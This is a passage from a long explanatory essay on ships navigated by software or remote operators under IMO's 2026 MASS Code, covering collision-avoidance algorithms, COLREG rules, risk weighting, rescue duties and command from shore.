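# Giving algorithms command of ships: the ethical questions and how much risk society should tolerate

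## What does it mean to give an algorithm command of a ship?

A merchant ship's master commands it, and a few officers take turns steering and keeping watch from the bridge. Over the past decade, shipbuilders, shipowners and software firms have begun to hand parts of this work to new systems. Some keep a ship on its route and steer it clear of other vessels with nobody touching the controls. Others let a qualified person in an office ashore do this over a data link. Regulators call a ship with such systems a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for international shipping, adopted the first international code for these ships, the MASS Code.

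In its Code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), IMO counts any ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". The provisions apply to each autonomous or remote function, even when people on board handle the rest. An ore carrier with a full crew but nobody on the bridge for part of the night can be a MASS, and so can a container ship with nobody aboard. More automation doesn't by itself make a ship a MASS, because IMO reserves the term for technology that augments or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do. The distinction isn't sharp, since the autopilot, which ships have carried since the 1920s, also replaced a helmsman.

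### What a master and a watch officer do

The master decides whether the ship sails, approves the route, chooses when to slow down for weather, and answers for the result to the owner and to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The master has unusual authority for an employee. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, neither the owner nor the charterer may stop a master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for the safety of life or the protection of the sea.

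The officer of the watch does most of the hour-by-hour navigation. This officer keeps a lookout by eye, ear and radar, checks the ship's position, judges whether another vessel is on a collision course, and turns or slows down as required by the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG), which cover lookout, right of way and avoiding action. The officer calls the master if visibility drops, traffic becomes worrying, or the officer is in doubt.

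For most of a voyage the master is not steering, and may well be asleep. Under the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW), the officer keeps charge of the watch when the master walks onto the bridge, until the master expressly takes over. The master also remains responsible when a pilot, the local expert who guides a ship into harbour, gives the helm orders.

Seafarers therefore have long practice in separating two things that a car driver never has to separate. *Command* is the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. *Control* is the carrying out of steering, speed and other actions. Control changes hands several times a day, while command stays with one person. (COLREG uses the word in another sense: a vessel "not under command" is one that cannot manoeuvre, whoever its captain may be.)

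The MASS Code contains 44 definitions, including one for control but none for command or master. IMO defines control as purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives, and divides it into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying out the decision. It also defines an "agent", which performs or supervises these steps and may be a human or software. Under these definitions, control includes decision-making, and software may have control.

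Strictly speaking, nobody who works within the Code proposes to give an algorithm command, because the Code keeps a human master responsible for every ship. But software can take over nearly everything the officer of the watch does, including deciding to alter course. Most of the ethical trouble comes from the question of what it means for masters to be responsible for decisions they did not make and perhaps did not know of until later. According to the report of the May 2026 session, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considered a discussion of how a master may delegate tasks and duties, and agreed that the Code needed no separate provisions on it "at this stage".

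### Remote, autonomous and mixed operation

In remote operation, a person outside the ship runs some or all of its functions. This person, called a remote operator, works in a remote operations centre. The Code sets out qualifications and training for remote operators. The operator watches camera pictures, radar and engine data on screens and sends orders back, both of which depend on the communications link with the ship.

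In autonomous operation, equipment determines what to do under specified conditions, without human intervention. The most relevant kind here is an autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship within those conditions. A person may still supervise it from the bridge or from shore, but if that person does nothing, the system keeps steering, whereas a remotely operated ship would have nobody steering it.

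IMO first tried to classify these arrangements in a scoping exercise between 2018 and 2021, which reviewed which existing treaties would cause difficulty for autonomous ships. The exercise used four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, seafarers are on board and some processes run automatically. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely and has no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

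The ladder of degrees is easy to remember, and people in the industry still use it, but it fits real ships badly. A vessel might have a full crew in harbour and none at sea, or its engines might run under remote supervision while software handles the navigation. Neither arrangement fits a single degree. The MASS Code uses *modes of operation* instead of defining degrees. Modes apply to single functions and may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. For each mode, IMO wants a description of which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs them, who or what supervises, and where each of them is. Even navigation is split into voyage planning, awareness of the surroundings, avoidance of collisions and groundings, and following the route, each of which can have its own mode.

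### One voyage through its modes

A container ship could leave port with a harbour crew, drop the crew off once it is clear of the coast, and pick up another crew at the far end of the voyage. Nobody routinely runs such a service across an ocean, but the Code provides for each step.

Before the ship sails, its flag state has approved a document that describes how the ship will operate. The core of this document is the *operational envelope*, the stated capabilities and limits within which the ship may operate. The envelope covers sea area, wind and waves, visibility, data link coverage and traffic density. IMO's model form suggests a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles as an example of a traffic limit. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but the navigation system should not be able to use the plan until the master has checked and approved it.

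In harbour, people on board steer, a pilot advises, and the master is on the bridge. When the crew leaves, command passes to another master in the remote operations centre. The Code allows several masters on one voyage but only one at a time, and the incoming master should get enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. Control also moves from ship to shore, but only one location should be able to exercise it at any moment, and displays ashore and on board should both show which one.

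In open water, the autonomous navigation system takes over. It detects another ship, assesses the risk of collision, and alters course in accordance with COLREG without anyone ordering it to. The remote operator sees the turn on a screen.

On the second night one of the radars fails. The others compensate, and the ship as a whole remains inside its envelope, so this is only a *degraded state* and the voyage continues. The next morning the ship nears a fishing ground where traffic is denser than the approved conditions for autonomous navigation allow. The remote operator takes over the steering. This is a planned change of mode, with criteria the designers wrote down beforehand, so the ship is still in normal operation.

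Suppose the ship then loses its link to shore through two simultaneous failures, since the Code asks for connections that survive a single one. Had the ship been navigating autonomously in empty water, its envelope might have let it carry on for a while without contact. But it was relying on a person ashore, so it can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a *fallback state*, which its designers defined and tested in advance. IMO does not prescribe the state. The ship might slow down and hold its position, steer for quieter water, or anchor if the sea is shallow enough. The state must not create an intolerable risk, and if the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available throughout normal operation. If the fallback state also fails, contingency plans come next.

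Holding position is not always safe, especially among fishing boats whose crews expect a large ship to keep moving. The Code also expects the ship to be able to notify its remote operators that it has entered a fallback state, but a broken link would stop that message unless the ship has another way to send it. Until the link returns, no human controls the ship, though one is still in command of it. Crewed ships have nothing quite like this, because an officer is on the bridge while the master sleeps, and if that officer collapses, someone else in the crew can reach the wheel.

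### Ships in service, trials and studies

When it adopted the Code, IMO (2026) said that a limited number of ships were fully crewless or remotely operated and that a growing number were in successful trials. The best-known examples are small ships on coastal routes. *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, began carrying fertiliser along a short stretch of the southern Norwegian coast in 2022, with a crew on board that the owner planned to withdraw in stages. The Chinese container ship *Zhi Fei* entered service the same year between Qingdao and the nearby port of Dongjiakou, with equipment for crewed, remote and autonomous operation. In Japan, the Nippon Foundation's MEGURI2040 programme ran autonomous trial voyages with coastal ships in early 2022, also with crews aboard. In each case, the publicised capability went beyond what the ships did in routine operation.

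The newest project has a more modest aim and involves a far bigger ship. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported in June 2026 that the Korean software firm Avikus, its parent company HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had begun a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" to find out when the bridge could be left empty. The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes that spends long periods on open ocean with little traffic. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to define when the bridge must be manned, taking into account how fast the crew can respond. The crew would stay on board and come to the bridge when the system called them.

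This is a study, and no ship is sailing without a bridge watch because of it. The co-chief executive of Avikus, which sells the system, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code. Avikus also has a type approval from DNV, a classification society (a private body that checks ships and equipment against technical standards, often on a flag state's behalf). But the approval covers a navigation support system, which assists a bridge team, and does not allow an owner to leave the bridge without an officer on watch. HD Hyundai already installs the support system as standard on new ships.

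Under the Code, a MASS Safety Certificate from the flag state, or an organisation acting for it, would entitle an owner to give an algorithm command of a ship. The applicant submits a description of the operation and a risk assessment, then tests the system. Simulation can form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials. The flag state may issue a provisional certificate for the trial period, limited to a set time and area. The certificate comes with a record that lists each function in every phase of the voyage, who or what performs it, and who or what supervises it and from where. This record is a better guide to how autonomous a ship is than a press release.

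Expectations have become more modest. Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, writes in Kei (2026), *MASS Momentum*, that attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations, all of which still rely on people on board or ashore. Kei is not a neutral observer, since ABS makes its money certifying ships and is a partner in the Polaris study. But an interested party would be more likely to oversell unmanned ships than to play them down, and the Polaris project supports his account.

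### The status of the MASS Code

After the scoping exercise, the Maritime Safety Committee, IMO's senior technical body, spent several years drafting the Code. By the committee's 109th session, in December 2024, a working group had finished the chapters on risk assessment, connectivity, and search and rescue. MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* reports that the committee then planned to adopt the Code in May 2026. It did so on schedule at its 111th session in London, with effect from 1 July 2026.

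The Code applies only to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which generally means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. Coastal services like those in Norway, China and Japan depend on national approval. Even for ships within its scope, the Code applies only where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It is also not mandatory. Its provisions use "should" throughout, and a flag state does not breach any treaty by ignoring them.

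That leaves the flag state to judge whether a novel ship meets the benchmark, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". According to IMO's session report, some delegations worried before adoption that many developing countries lack the technical expertise, regulatory preparation and institutions to oversee such ships effectively. I take that worry seriously because shipowners can choose where to register, and a lenient or overstretched authority may attract the ships that need a strict one.

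According to ABS's *Brief* on the May session, the committee plans an "experience-building phase" in which governments and industry will monitor how the Code works in practice and use the results to write a mandatory version. The committee has also left some difficult questions to this phase. For example, when Saudi Arabia proposed that the Code cover the interaction between people and automation, the committee agreed to take up the subject later, with evidence from ships in operation.

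The phase itself still needs rules. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the May session produced a draft framework, which the committee's 112th session is due to develop further in December 2026. IMO has tasked that session with re-establishing the working group for this purpose. The framework matters because flag states have been free to certify ships under the Code since July 2026, and any data the earliest operators fail to record can't be analysed later. A common template for reporting what happens on those ships, and a place to store the reports, are still items on the road map.

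Work on the mandatory code is due to start in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, together with a new chapter of SOLAS, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The road map also includes a check on whether the mandatory text is mature enough, which could delay its entry into force.

### The questions that follow

Giving an algorithm command of a ship raises ethical questions about judgement and accountability. The officer of the watch does more than apply rules, so one question is what the ship loses or gains when software decides whether a fishing boat's odd movement is a threat. Another is whether a master ashore should have to answer for a turn that no human ordered, or for what the ship did while the link to shore was down.

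Another question is how much risk people should tolerate from such ships. The benchmark "expected of a conventional ship" gives no numerical level of risk, and conventional ships collide, run aground and kill people every year. The people who would bear the new risk, such as the crews of those fishing boats, are often not the ones who would save on wages.

The last question is how much harm delay would do, and it is in tension with the others. If software on watch would prevent some of the accidents that tired or distracted officers now cause, then each year spent proving it safe also allows deaths that it could have prevented. If it would not, the years of caution before 2032 do little harm.

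## What does the software decide that a mariner used to judge?

When an officer of the watch sights another ship, the officer needs to know how close it will come and how soon, which navigators call the distance and time at the closest point of approach. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system in which students report both figures for the threatening vessel, then name the collision rule that applies and recommend a manoeuvre. Collision-avoidance software goes through much the same steps every few seconds or faster. The arithmetic is easy for a computer, but deciding how to respond takes judgement, which comes from the people who build the software.

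### The closest point of approach

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). A second ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, is heading west at the same speed. Each is 4 miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide there in 20 minutes unless somebody acts.

Software works out how close two ships will pass by treating its own ship as stationary. Seen from the northbound ship, the westbound one starts 5.7 miles away to the north-east and approaches at 17 knots, which combines the motion of both ships. If r is the relative position and v the relative velocity, the time to the closest approach is t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the distance at that moment is the length of r + vt. Here t is 20 minutes and the distance is zero, so the ships are on course to collide. An officer without a computer can spot the same danger with a compass, because the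 other ship's bearing stays north-east while the ship grows larger in view.

Under COLREG, when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way and should avoid passing ahead if it can. So the northbound ship must give way, usually by turning to starboard and passing behind the other. A 30-degree turn made at once clears the westbound ship by about 1.5 miles, and a 60-degree turn by about 2.8 miles. If the northbound ship waits ten minutes, a 30-degree turn leaves only about 0.7 miles between them. Meanwhile, the westbound ship must hold its course and speed so that its path stays predictable.

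There is no formula for deciding whether 1.5 miles is enough. On a crewed ship, the master usually writes a minimum distance into the standing orders and asks to be called if the officer can't keep to it. For software, somebody has to choose that minimum before the voyage.

Many planners then generate a large number of possible tracks and predict where other vessels will be along each one. They score each track by adding up penalties for coming close to other vessels, leaving the planned route, losing time or turning sharply. Engineers call this sum a *cost function*, and the ship follows the track with the lowest total. Each penalty has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts.

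### A small boat to starboard

Suppose a small boat is lying still one mile from the northbound ship, 60 degrees to the right of its bow. With the 60-degree turn, the ship would hit the boat. The software compares three other manoeuvres: turning 20 degrees, turning 30 degrees, and holding course but slowing to 6 knots until the westbound ship has passed. The example assumes each takes effect at once, which makes slowing down look better than it is, because a big ship loses speed slowly.

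Suppose the software scores each option by adding one weight divided by the passing distance from the ship, another weight divided by the passing distance from the boat, and 0.2 points for each minute lost, then picks the option with the lowest score. The last three columns give the scores for three choices of weights, with the ship's weight first.

| Manoeuvre | Miles from ship | Miles from boat | Minutes lost | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 3 and 1 | Weights 3 and 3 |
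|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 degrees | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1 | **2.8** | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Turn 30 degrees | 1.46 | 0.50 | 2 | 3.1 | **4.5** | 8.5 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.79 | 0.87 | 12 | 4.1 | 5.2 | **7.5** |

With equal weights of 1, the software turns 20 degrees and passes within a mile of both vessels. A designer might triple the weight on the other ship, reasoning that a collision between two large vessels would do the most damage. The software then turns 30 degrees and passes the boat at half a mile, closer than in either of the other two manoeuvres. If the designer triples the weight on the boat too, the software slows its own ship and stays further from both vessels, and the ship's owner loses ten more minutes than with the 30-degree turn.

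The sea, the vessels and the arithmetic are the same in all three cases. Only the weights differ, and they determine whether the people in the boat get a smaller safety margin or the shipowner's vessel is delayed. The people in the boat will never know that someone made this choice.

An officer makes the same trade-off without numbers, and may make it badly when hurrying to reach a berth. But an officer with binoculars can also see whether someone on the boat is bent over a dead outboard engine, and so unlikely to move off suddenly, or hauling in an anchor and perhaps about to leave. The boat's activity also matters legally. Under COLREG, a power-driven ship under way must keep clear of a vessel fishing with gear that restricts its manoeuvrability, but this rule doesn't cover anglers trailing lines. The software therefore has to classify the boat before it can apply the right rule.

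### Weights in published planners

The numbers in the table are invented, but real planners use the same kind of numbers. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) has weights for keeping to the desired track, for avoiding moving vessels and for avoiding fixed obstacles, and calls them "tuning parameters". The term is ordinary in engineering, but it makes a decision about who bears which risk sound like a technical adjustment.

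Value judgements are more visible in the planner described in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), which was tested in a simulation of a 36-metre vessel entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund. At points along each candidate track, the software estimates how likely a collision or grounding is and how bad it would be. It gives 0 points to a negligible outcome, 4 to a marginal one, 16 to a moderate one, 64 to a critical one and 256 to a catastrophic one. Critical outcomes include a holed hull, serious injuries and a small fuel spill. The catastrophic level covers loss of life, the total loss of the vessel and a large oil spill in the harbour.

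On this scale, one death counts the same as ten deaths or the sinking of an empty ship. Four groups of seriously injured people count the same as one death. The planner converts the points into a risk index between 0 and 1 and rejects any track that exceeds 0.15 at any sampled point. Below that limit, it weighs risk against distance. With the published weights, and ignoring turns, it would sail about 90 extra metres through riskless water to avoid one metre with an index of 0.1. If several vessels are near, it considers only the one that will pass closest, whether that is a tanker or a kayak.

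Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are for a demonstration and that they did not calibrate the probabilities to accident data, so the index can only be used to compare places with each other. Their framework could also hold separate scales for people, the ship and the environment, but somebody would still have to set the values on each scale and decide how to combine them.

Carey (2023), in *Contractual and Tortious Maritime Liability Regimes and the Introduction of Autonomous Vessels*, relays the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer's argument that software decisions reflect the ethical values of whoever designs the algorithm. This may overstate how deliberate designers' choices are. An engineer may adjust a weight until the ship's tracks look sensible on a screen without having any view on the worth of a fisherman's life, but the ship will still act on that weight.

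A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in one good make up for any loss in another. In the table, a big enough saving in time would justify passing the boat at any distance above zero. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) therefore rank concerns instead of weighing them. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions above the rules on who gives way. A ship's private aims, such as saving time, come below every legal concern and can only break ties. Lercher and colleagues prove that an owner who adds private aims, or a regulator who adds priorities, can narrow the set of legal outcomes but never widen it. An inspector can check the ranking and trace each broken rule to the concern that outranked it.

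Ranking is easier to defend in public than a list of weights, but it still depends on numbers. In this scheme a collision counts only if two vessels come within a set radius of each other. Leaving aside the encounter rules, a radius of 0.4 miles would make all three of the small boat's manoeuvres count as equally safe, and the software would choose the 20-degree turn to save the owner time. At 0.7 miles, only slowing down would qualify. Lercher and colleagues also grade collisions by the relative speed of the vessels, without considering the number of people aboard.

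### Rules that rest on judgement

COLREG's drafters left many numbers out. Under Rule 2, as published in the Irish Statute Book, nothing in the rules excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew from neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". They must also take account of special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A mariner can therefore be at fault for breaking the rules and also for following them for too long.

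Rule 5 requires a ship to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" in order to make a full appraisal of the situation, according to IMO's *COLREG*, a summary of the regulations. Under Rule 8, a ship must take avoiding action in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship. The change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and it should not create another close-quarters situation. The 20-degree turn in the table is doubtful on both counts.

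Programmers have started to replace COLREG's descriptive wording with numbers. COLREG defines a head-on encounter as one between ships on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". *Staying on Spec* (2026), on monitoring ships against the rules in real time, defines it as an approach from within 10 degrees either side of the bow. A ship that approaches from further to the right is crossing. In a head-on encounter both ships turn to starboard, while in a crossing only one does, so near that limit a degree of sensor error can change whether one ship or both must turn. COLREG requires an officer in any doubt to assume a head-on encounter, which works well for people, but for software somebody also has to define what counts as doubt.

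*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) defines "early" by requiring the ship to manoeuvre within a set time and resolve the risk within twice that time. The time limits make the rule testable, which is their purpose. A good officer would vary the time with the depth of water, the size of the ships and how steadily the other ship seems to be steering.

Departure from the rules is the hardest part to program. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) handles it by drawing three zones around each vessel: an outer one that the ship may enter, a middle one that it should preferably avoid, and an inner one that it should stay out of. The zones are lopsided, so the planner tends to choose manoeuvres that follow the rules. The ship can still ignore those rules if the other vessel breaks them, but it must then leave more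 clearance. This is a sensible, if rough, imitation of seamanship.

The rules also have a gap, because they describe encounters between only two vessels. Lercher and colleagues give the example of a ship being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses from starboard. The ship must hold its course for the overtaking vessel but turn for the crossing one. A mariner resolves this conflict by experience and perhaps a radio call. Lercher and colleagues tested their ranking in seven simulated encounters with two to four vessels. They could show that every broken rule either had to give way to a concern that was not ranked lower or was impossible to obey with the manoeuvres available.

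*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports experiments in which two vessels completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters with no collisions or rule violations. In the head-on encounter shown in detail, each vessel planned to do half of the avoiding and predicted that the other would do the same.

These results are encouraging but easy to overinterpret. Both vessels in the twenty encounters ran the same planner, which correctly assumed that the other vessel would behave like its own. Lercher and colleagues assume that vessels follow the legal ranking and can exchange proposed tracks. A yacht skipper who has fallen asleep, or a fisherman who turns back for a lost net, meets neither condition.

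Software may well be a better lookout in one respect, since it can watch in every direction on every sensor all night. Whether it can understand what it picks up is less certain. For example, one short whistle blast means "I am altering my course to starboard". On larger vessels in US waters, the person on watch must also state the ship's intentions by radio when necessary. Marine Link notes that US courts treat failure to use these signals or answer calls as grounds for liability, and considers it an open question whether speech and sound recognition will satisfy the rules.

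### Can anyone write seamanship down?

According to *Safety of autonomous shipping*, a navigator has to decide how long to keep following the rules in an encounter and when to do whatever avoids a collision. COLREG gives no distance or time for this and does not define the ordinary practice of seamen. The sceptics argue that the numbers are missing for good reason, because the right moment depends on circumstances that no list could fully cover.

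In the worked encounter, the westbound ship also faces a hard decision if the northbound ship does nothing. It must hold its course at first, may act once it is clear that the other is not giving way, and must act once the other can no longer avoid the collision alone. Three minutes before impact the ships are about 0.85 miles apart, and a 300-metre ship can need more than half a mile to turn. But if the westbound ship acts too early, the northbound ship may finally turn too, and both may head into the same water. A fixed rule to act, say, six minutes before impact would suit only some pairs of ships.

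Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish report on COLREG algorithms, notes that the settings for avoiding close encounters may differ between algorithms, so two compliant ships could behave differently in the same situation. It adds that building in the experience and flexibility of seafarers would require machine learning, more advanced neural networks and a massive amount of data. *COLREGS*, a magazine article discussed on a mariners' forum, argues that computers could learn good seamanship, since they learned chess and Go. A forum member replied that comparing ships at sea to a board game was "very questionable". The objection has force because Go has complete rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn which moves worked. At sea, a reckless manoeuvre usually ends without a collision, so it looks like a good one in the record.

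The strongest reply to the sceptics is that people break the rules too, and even experienced officers disagree about what the rules are. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which violations of the rules were the largest factor. Philip Roche, a shipping lawyer, thinks the collision between the container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra 1* shows that experienced deck officers may not know which ship has to give way, and that good seafaring behaviour is not a fixed standard. Judges also disagreed about that collision, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court overruled both lower courts on whether the crossing rule had applied.

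If captains and judges can't agree on the right answer, it is unfair to fault software for lacking it. Software should be compared with the officers who stand watches now, including tired ones. But one officer's misjudgement endangers only the ships nearby, while a badly chosen trigger will fail in the same way on every ship that runs the software, though it is also easier to correct once somebody notices. So a few odd encounters should worry a regulator more if they come from software than if they come from many different officers.

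Porathe, who studies ship navigation, asks in the subtitle of *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* whether the collision rules need numbers or whether "the ordinary practice of seamen" is specific enough. Software already uses such numbers, but they are in each developer's settings, where the crew of an approaching ship can't look them up. A published default minimum for safe distance and time to act, which a ship could go below only with a reason, would help the people on both bridges. It would not capture seamanship, and masters would still need the freedom to depart from it.

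### Should an empty ship take the greater risk?

Terry Ogg, who has investigated collisions for shipowners and insurers, would change the collision rules so that a crewless autonomous ship must keep clear of crewed ones. In *Roboethics and the Collision Regulations* (2018), he starts from the requirement that such a ship perform better than a bridge team that makes no mistakes, since otherwise there is no point in having it. When it meets a crewed ship, only the crewed ship's people can make an error on board, and they are more likely to do so because the situation is new to them. Ogg concludes that the autonomous ship, as the better performer, should be responsible for avoiding a collision, at least initially. He also objects in principle to giving machines privileges over people.

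If the northbound ship in the worked encounter has a crew and the westbound one is uncrewed, COLREG says the crew must manoeuvre around the uncrewed ship, whereas Ogg's rule would make the uncrewed ship manoeuvre around them. Ogg would keep the ordinary rules if a person on board or ashore is steering. He would also keep them between two machine-controlled ships, so that crewed vessels nearby can anticipate what both will do.

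IMO has taken the opposite approach. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should comply with COLREG like any other, so an empty ship has the right to stand on whenever a crewed ship would. Other crews then do not need to find out whether anyone is steering the ship ahead, which may change from one hour to the next. If autonomous ships always yielded, skippers in busy waters might learn to cut across their bows, and a loaded tanker in a dredged channel often has no room to give way. Ogg's proposal makes most sense in open water, where an early turn delays an empty ship by a few minutes.

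His argument about privileges is weaker than his argument about error. Letting a machine hold its course doesn't give it a right, because the rule exists to make both vessels predictable, which benefits the other vessel's crew.

A harder case arises when every option does harm. A ship with nobody aboard might have to either hit a fishing boat or run aground on a sandbank. A master with a crew would have to weigh their lives against the fishermen's, but on an empty ship the case for the sandbank looks overwhelming, and a planner that rated the loss of a ship and the loss of a life equally would get it wrong. Under the Code, action to avoid a collision should not lead to another situation that presents intolerable risk to "the MASS, other ships or the marine environment". This is not much help, because the list is not ranked and includes people only as part of a ship.

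The software should accept more damage to a ship with nobody aboard than to a crewed one. But a grounding can harm more than the ship. Fuel may leak, the wreck may block a channel, and salvage crews may have to board it in bad weather. Deliberately grounding a chemical tanker is a poor choice even when nobody is aboard. Designers could account for both points by ranking harm to people on its own scale above property damage, and the flag state could ask to see that scale before it certifies the ship.

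### Do machines need fear?

A related complaint is that software, unlike a mariner, has no life to lose. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, Ingrid Utne, a professor of marine safety in Trondheim and co-author of the Kristiansund planner, says that robots must learn to assess risk more as people do. Many control systems treat danger as the distance to the nearest vessel. She wants them to account for grounding, fire, capsizing and the weather forecast too, and says designers often bring in risk analysis only after they have written the algorithms.

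Fear makes an officer on the bridge slow down in thickening fog before any rule requires it, or call the master because something feels wrong. A program without an equivalent will sail at full speed up to its limits. The risk index in the Kristiansund planner is meant to be such an equivalent. It rises before contact is likely and makes the ship go around the hazard. But the index covers only hazards that an analyst put in the model, while a frightened officer may react to something nobody has listed.

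Fear doesn't always protect human crews either. The article discusses the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*, which collided with the tanker *Sola TS* near Bergen in November 2018. The collision tore a hole almost 50 metres long in the frigate's side, but all 137 people on board survived. The officers had good reason to be afraid, but they had not understood that the tanker was moving. A crew in that position may feel fear too late for it to help, and panic can make the last manoeuvre worse. It is better to design software that becomes more cautious as its uncertainty grows. If the system can't tell what a light is, it should slow down and call someone. Designers can build and test that behaviour without deciding whether a ship can be afraid.

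### People in distress

A lookout also protects people who are not on a collision course with the ship. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and SOLAS, masters must go to the aid of people in distress at sea as fast as they can, if their ships are in a position to help. The Law of the Sea convention limits this duty when helping would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. With nobody aboard, only danger to the ship can excuse not helping, so the duty is stricter on paper, but there is no crew to pull people from the water.

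Chapter 21 of the MASS Code keeps the SOLAS duty to help people in distress at sea on the master, who may be ashore. Each ship and its remote operations centre should have a plan that enables the master to help. Survivors should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew, stay aboard until they can reach a place of safety, and talk to the remote operations centre. The chapter sets no performance level for lifting people from the water when they are too weak to climb. A flag state may agree to waive chapters in this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate. If it waived Chapter 21, the master would still have the SOLAS duty, but the provisions that make it workable would no longer apply.

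Civil MRCC's *Commercial vessels in Search and Rescue*, by activists who document distress cases in the central Mediterranean, reports that merchant ships there search for boats, take people on board, hand over food, water and fuel, and shelter small boats from wind and waves. A crewless ship could search, give shelter, relay messages and perhaps release life rafts, but taking people aboard would be harder. In October 2016 the tanker *Okyroe*, with a crew of 21, rescued 1,536 people from rubber dinghies, according to Marine Link. Coming close is also dangerous. Rudolph (2022) recounts how 800 people drowned in April 2015 when a migrant boat crashed into the merchant ship *King Jacob*. A similar collision could happen when a crewless ship approaches an overcrowded boat, and nobody would be on deck to throw a rope.

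How many lives depend on merchant crews varies enormously with time and place:

- Seatrade Maritime gives a United Nations figure of 40,000 people rescued by merchant ships in 2014, a year in which Mediterranean crossings rose sharply.
- Forced Migration Review counts at least 1,001 people saved in the Mediterranean between 2022 and 2024, in 22 rescues that commercial ships carried out or assisted.
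- Professional Mariner puts the lives saved through Amver, a voluntary system that helps rescue centres find the nearest participating ship, at nearly 6,500 from 1999 to 2023, or about 260 a year.
- Amver itself reports 164 people rescued in 2025. Cruise ships, which the MASS Code does not cover, picked up 113 of them. Other ships rescued 51, and a single ship accounted for 40 of those.

Amver's totals evidently leave out most of the Mediterranean rescues, so nobody can simply add these figures up. But they suggest that crewless cargo ships would lead to few deaths in an ordinary year and possibly a great many in a crisis.

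Rescue would suffer mostly because the nearest crew would be further away. If ships were scattered at random over an ocean, the average distance from an emergency to the nearest crewed ship would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of crewed ships. Halving that number would therefore put the nearest crew about 40 per cent further away, and twice as far along a single shipping lane. People in cold water may not survive the extra hours. The number of ships available to help is already falling for other reasons. The daily average in Amver's system fell from 7,776 ships in 2015 to 5,825 in 2025.

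Crewed ships don't always stop to help, either. Civil MRCC found merchant ships involved in only 2 to 6 per cent of the distress cases it has recorded since 2019, and believes that some companies route around areas where they might meet a boat in trouble. Rudolph cites reports of ships passing people in distress. Passing them would be easier with a crewless ship, because nobody aboard would have to watch. But the operator could find it harder to deny having seen anything if it had to keep the camera and radar recordings and give them to the rescue authorities.

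## Can experienced mariners ashore keep real command?

The master of a crewless ship makes every decision, including whether to send it towards people in the water, using only pictures and readings on a screen. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should hold qualifications at least equal to those STCW sets for seafarers, and also train for remote work. A master ashore formally has as much command as one on the bridge, but that command is real only if they can notice trouble, understand it and act in time.

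IMO sets one firm limit on command from shore, which is that the master should be on board whenever crew or anyone else is. Only an empty ship can therefore have a master ashore, though a ship with a small crew may still use remote operators. The wording is broad enough to include a repair team and, read literally, survivors picked up at sea, though the drafters can hardly have meant that a master must join the ship after a rescue.

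### What a person ashore sees, hears and misses

Besides keeping a lookout, an officer on the bridge feels the ship move. From the way it rolls, slams into waves and answers the helm, the officer learns how it will handle in that sea with that cargo. Researchers call this skill "ship sense". In the opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026), who works in ship technical operations, points out that an experienced engineer on a round below deck may similarly notice an unusual vibration, smell or leak.

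A remote operator sits in a room that doesn't move and has to work out the ship's situation from several screens, sometimes with sound. Better equipment can replace some of the missing cues. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a Norwegian project in which university researchers and companies are developing new remote operations centres and studying how operators can stay aware of a ship's situation.

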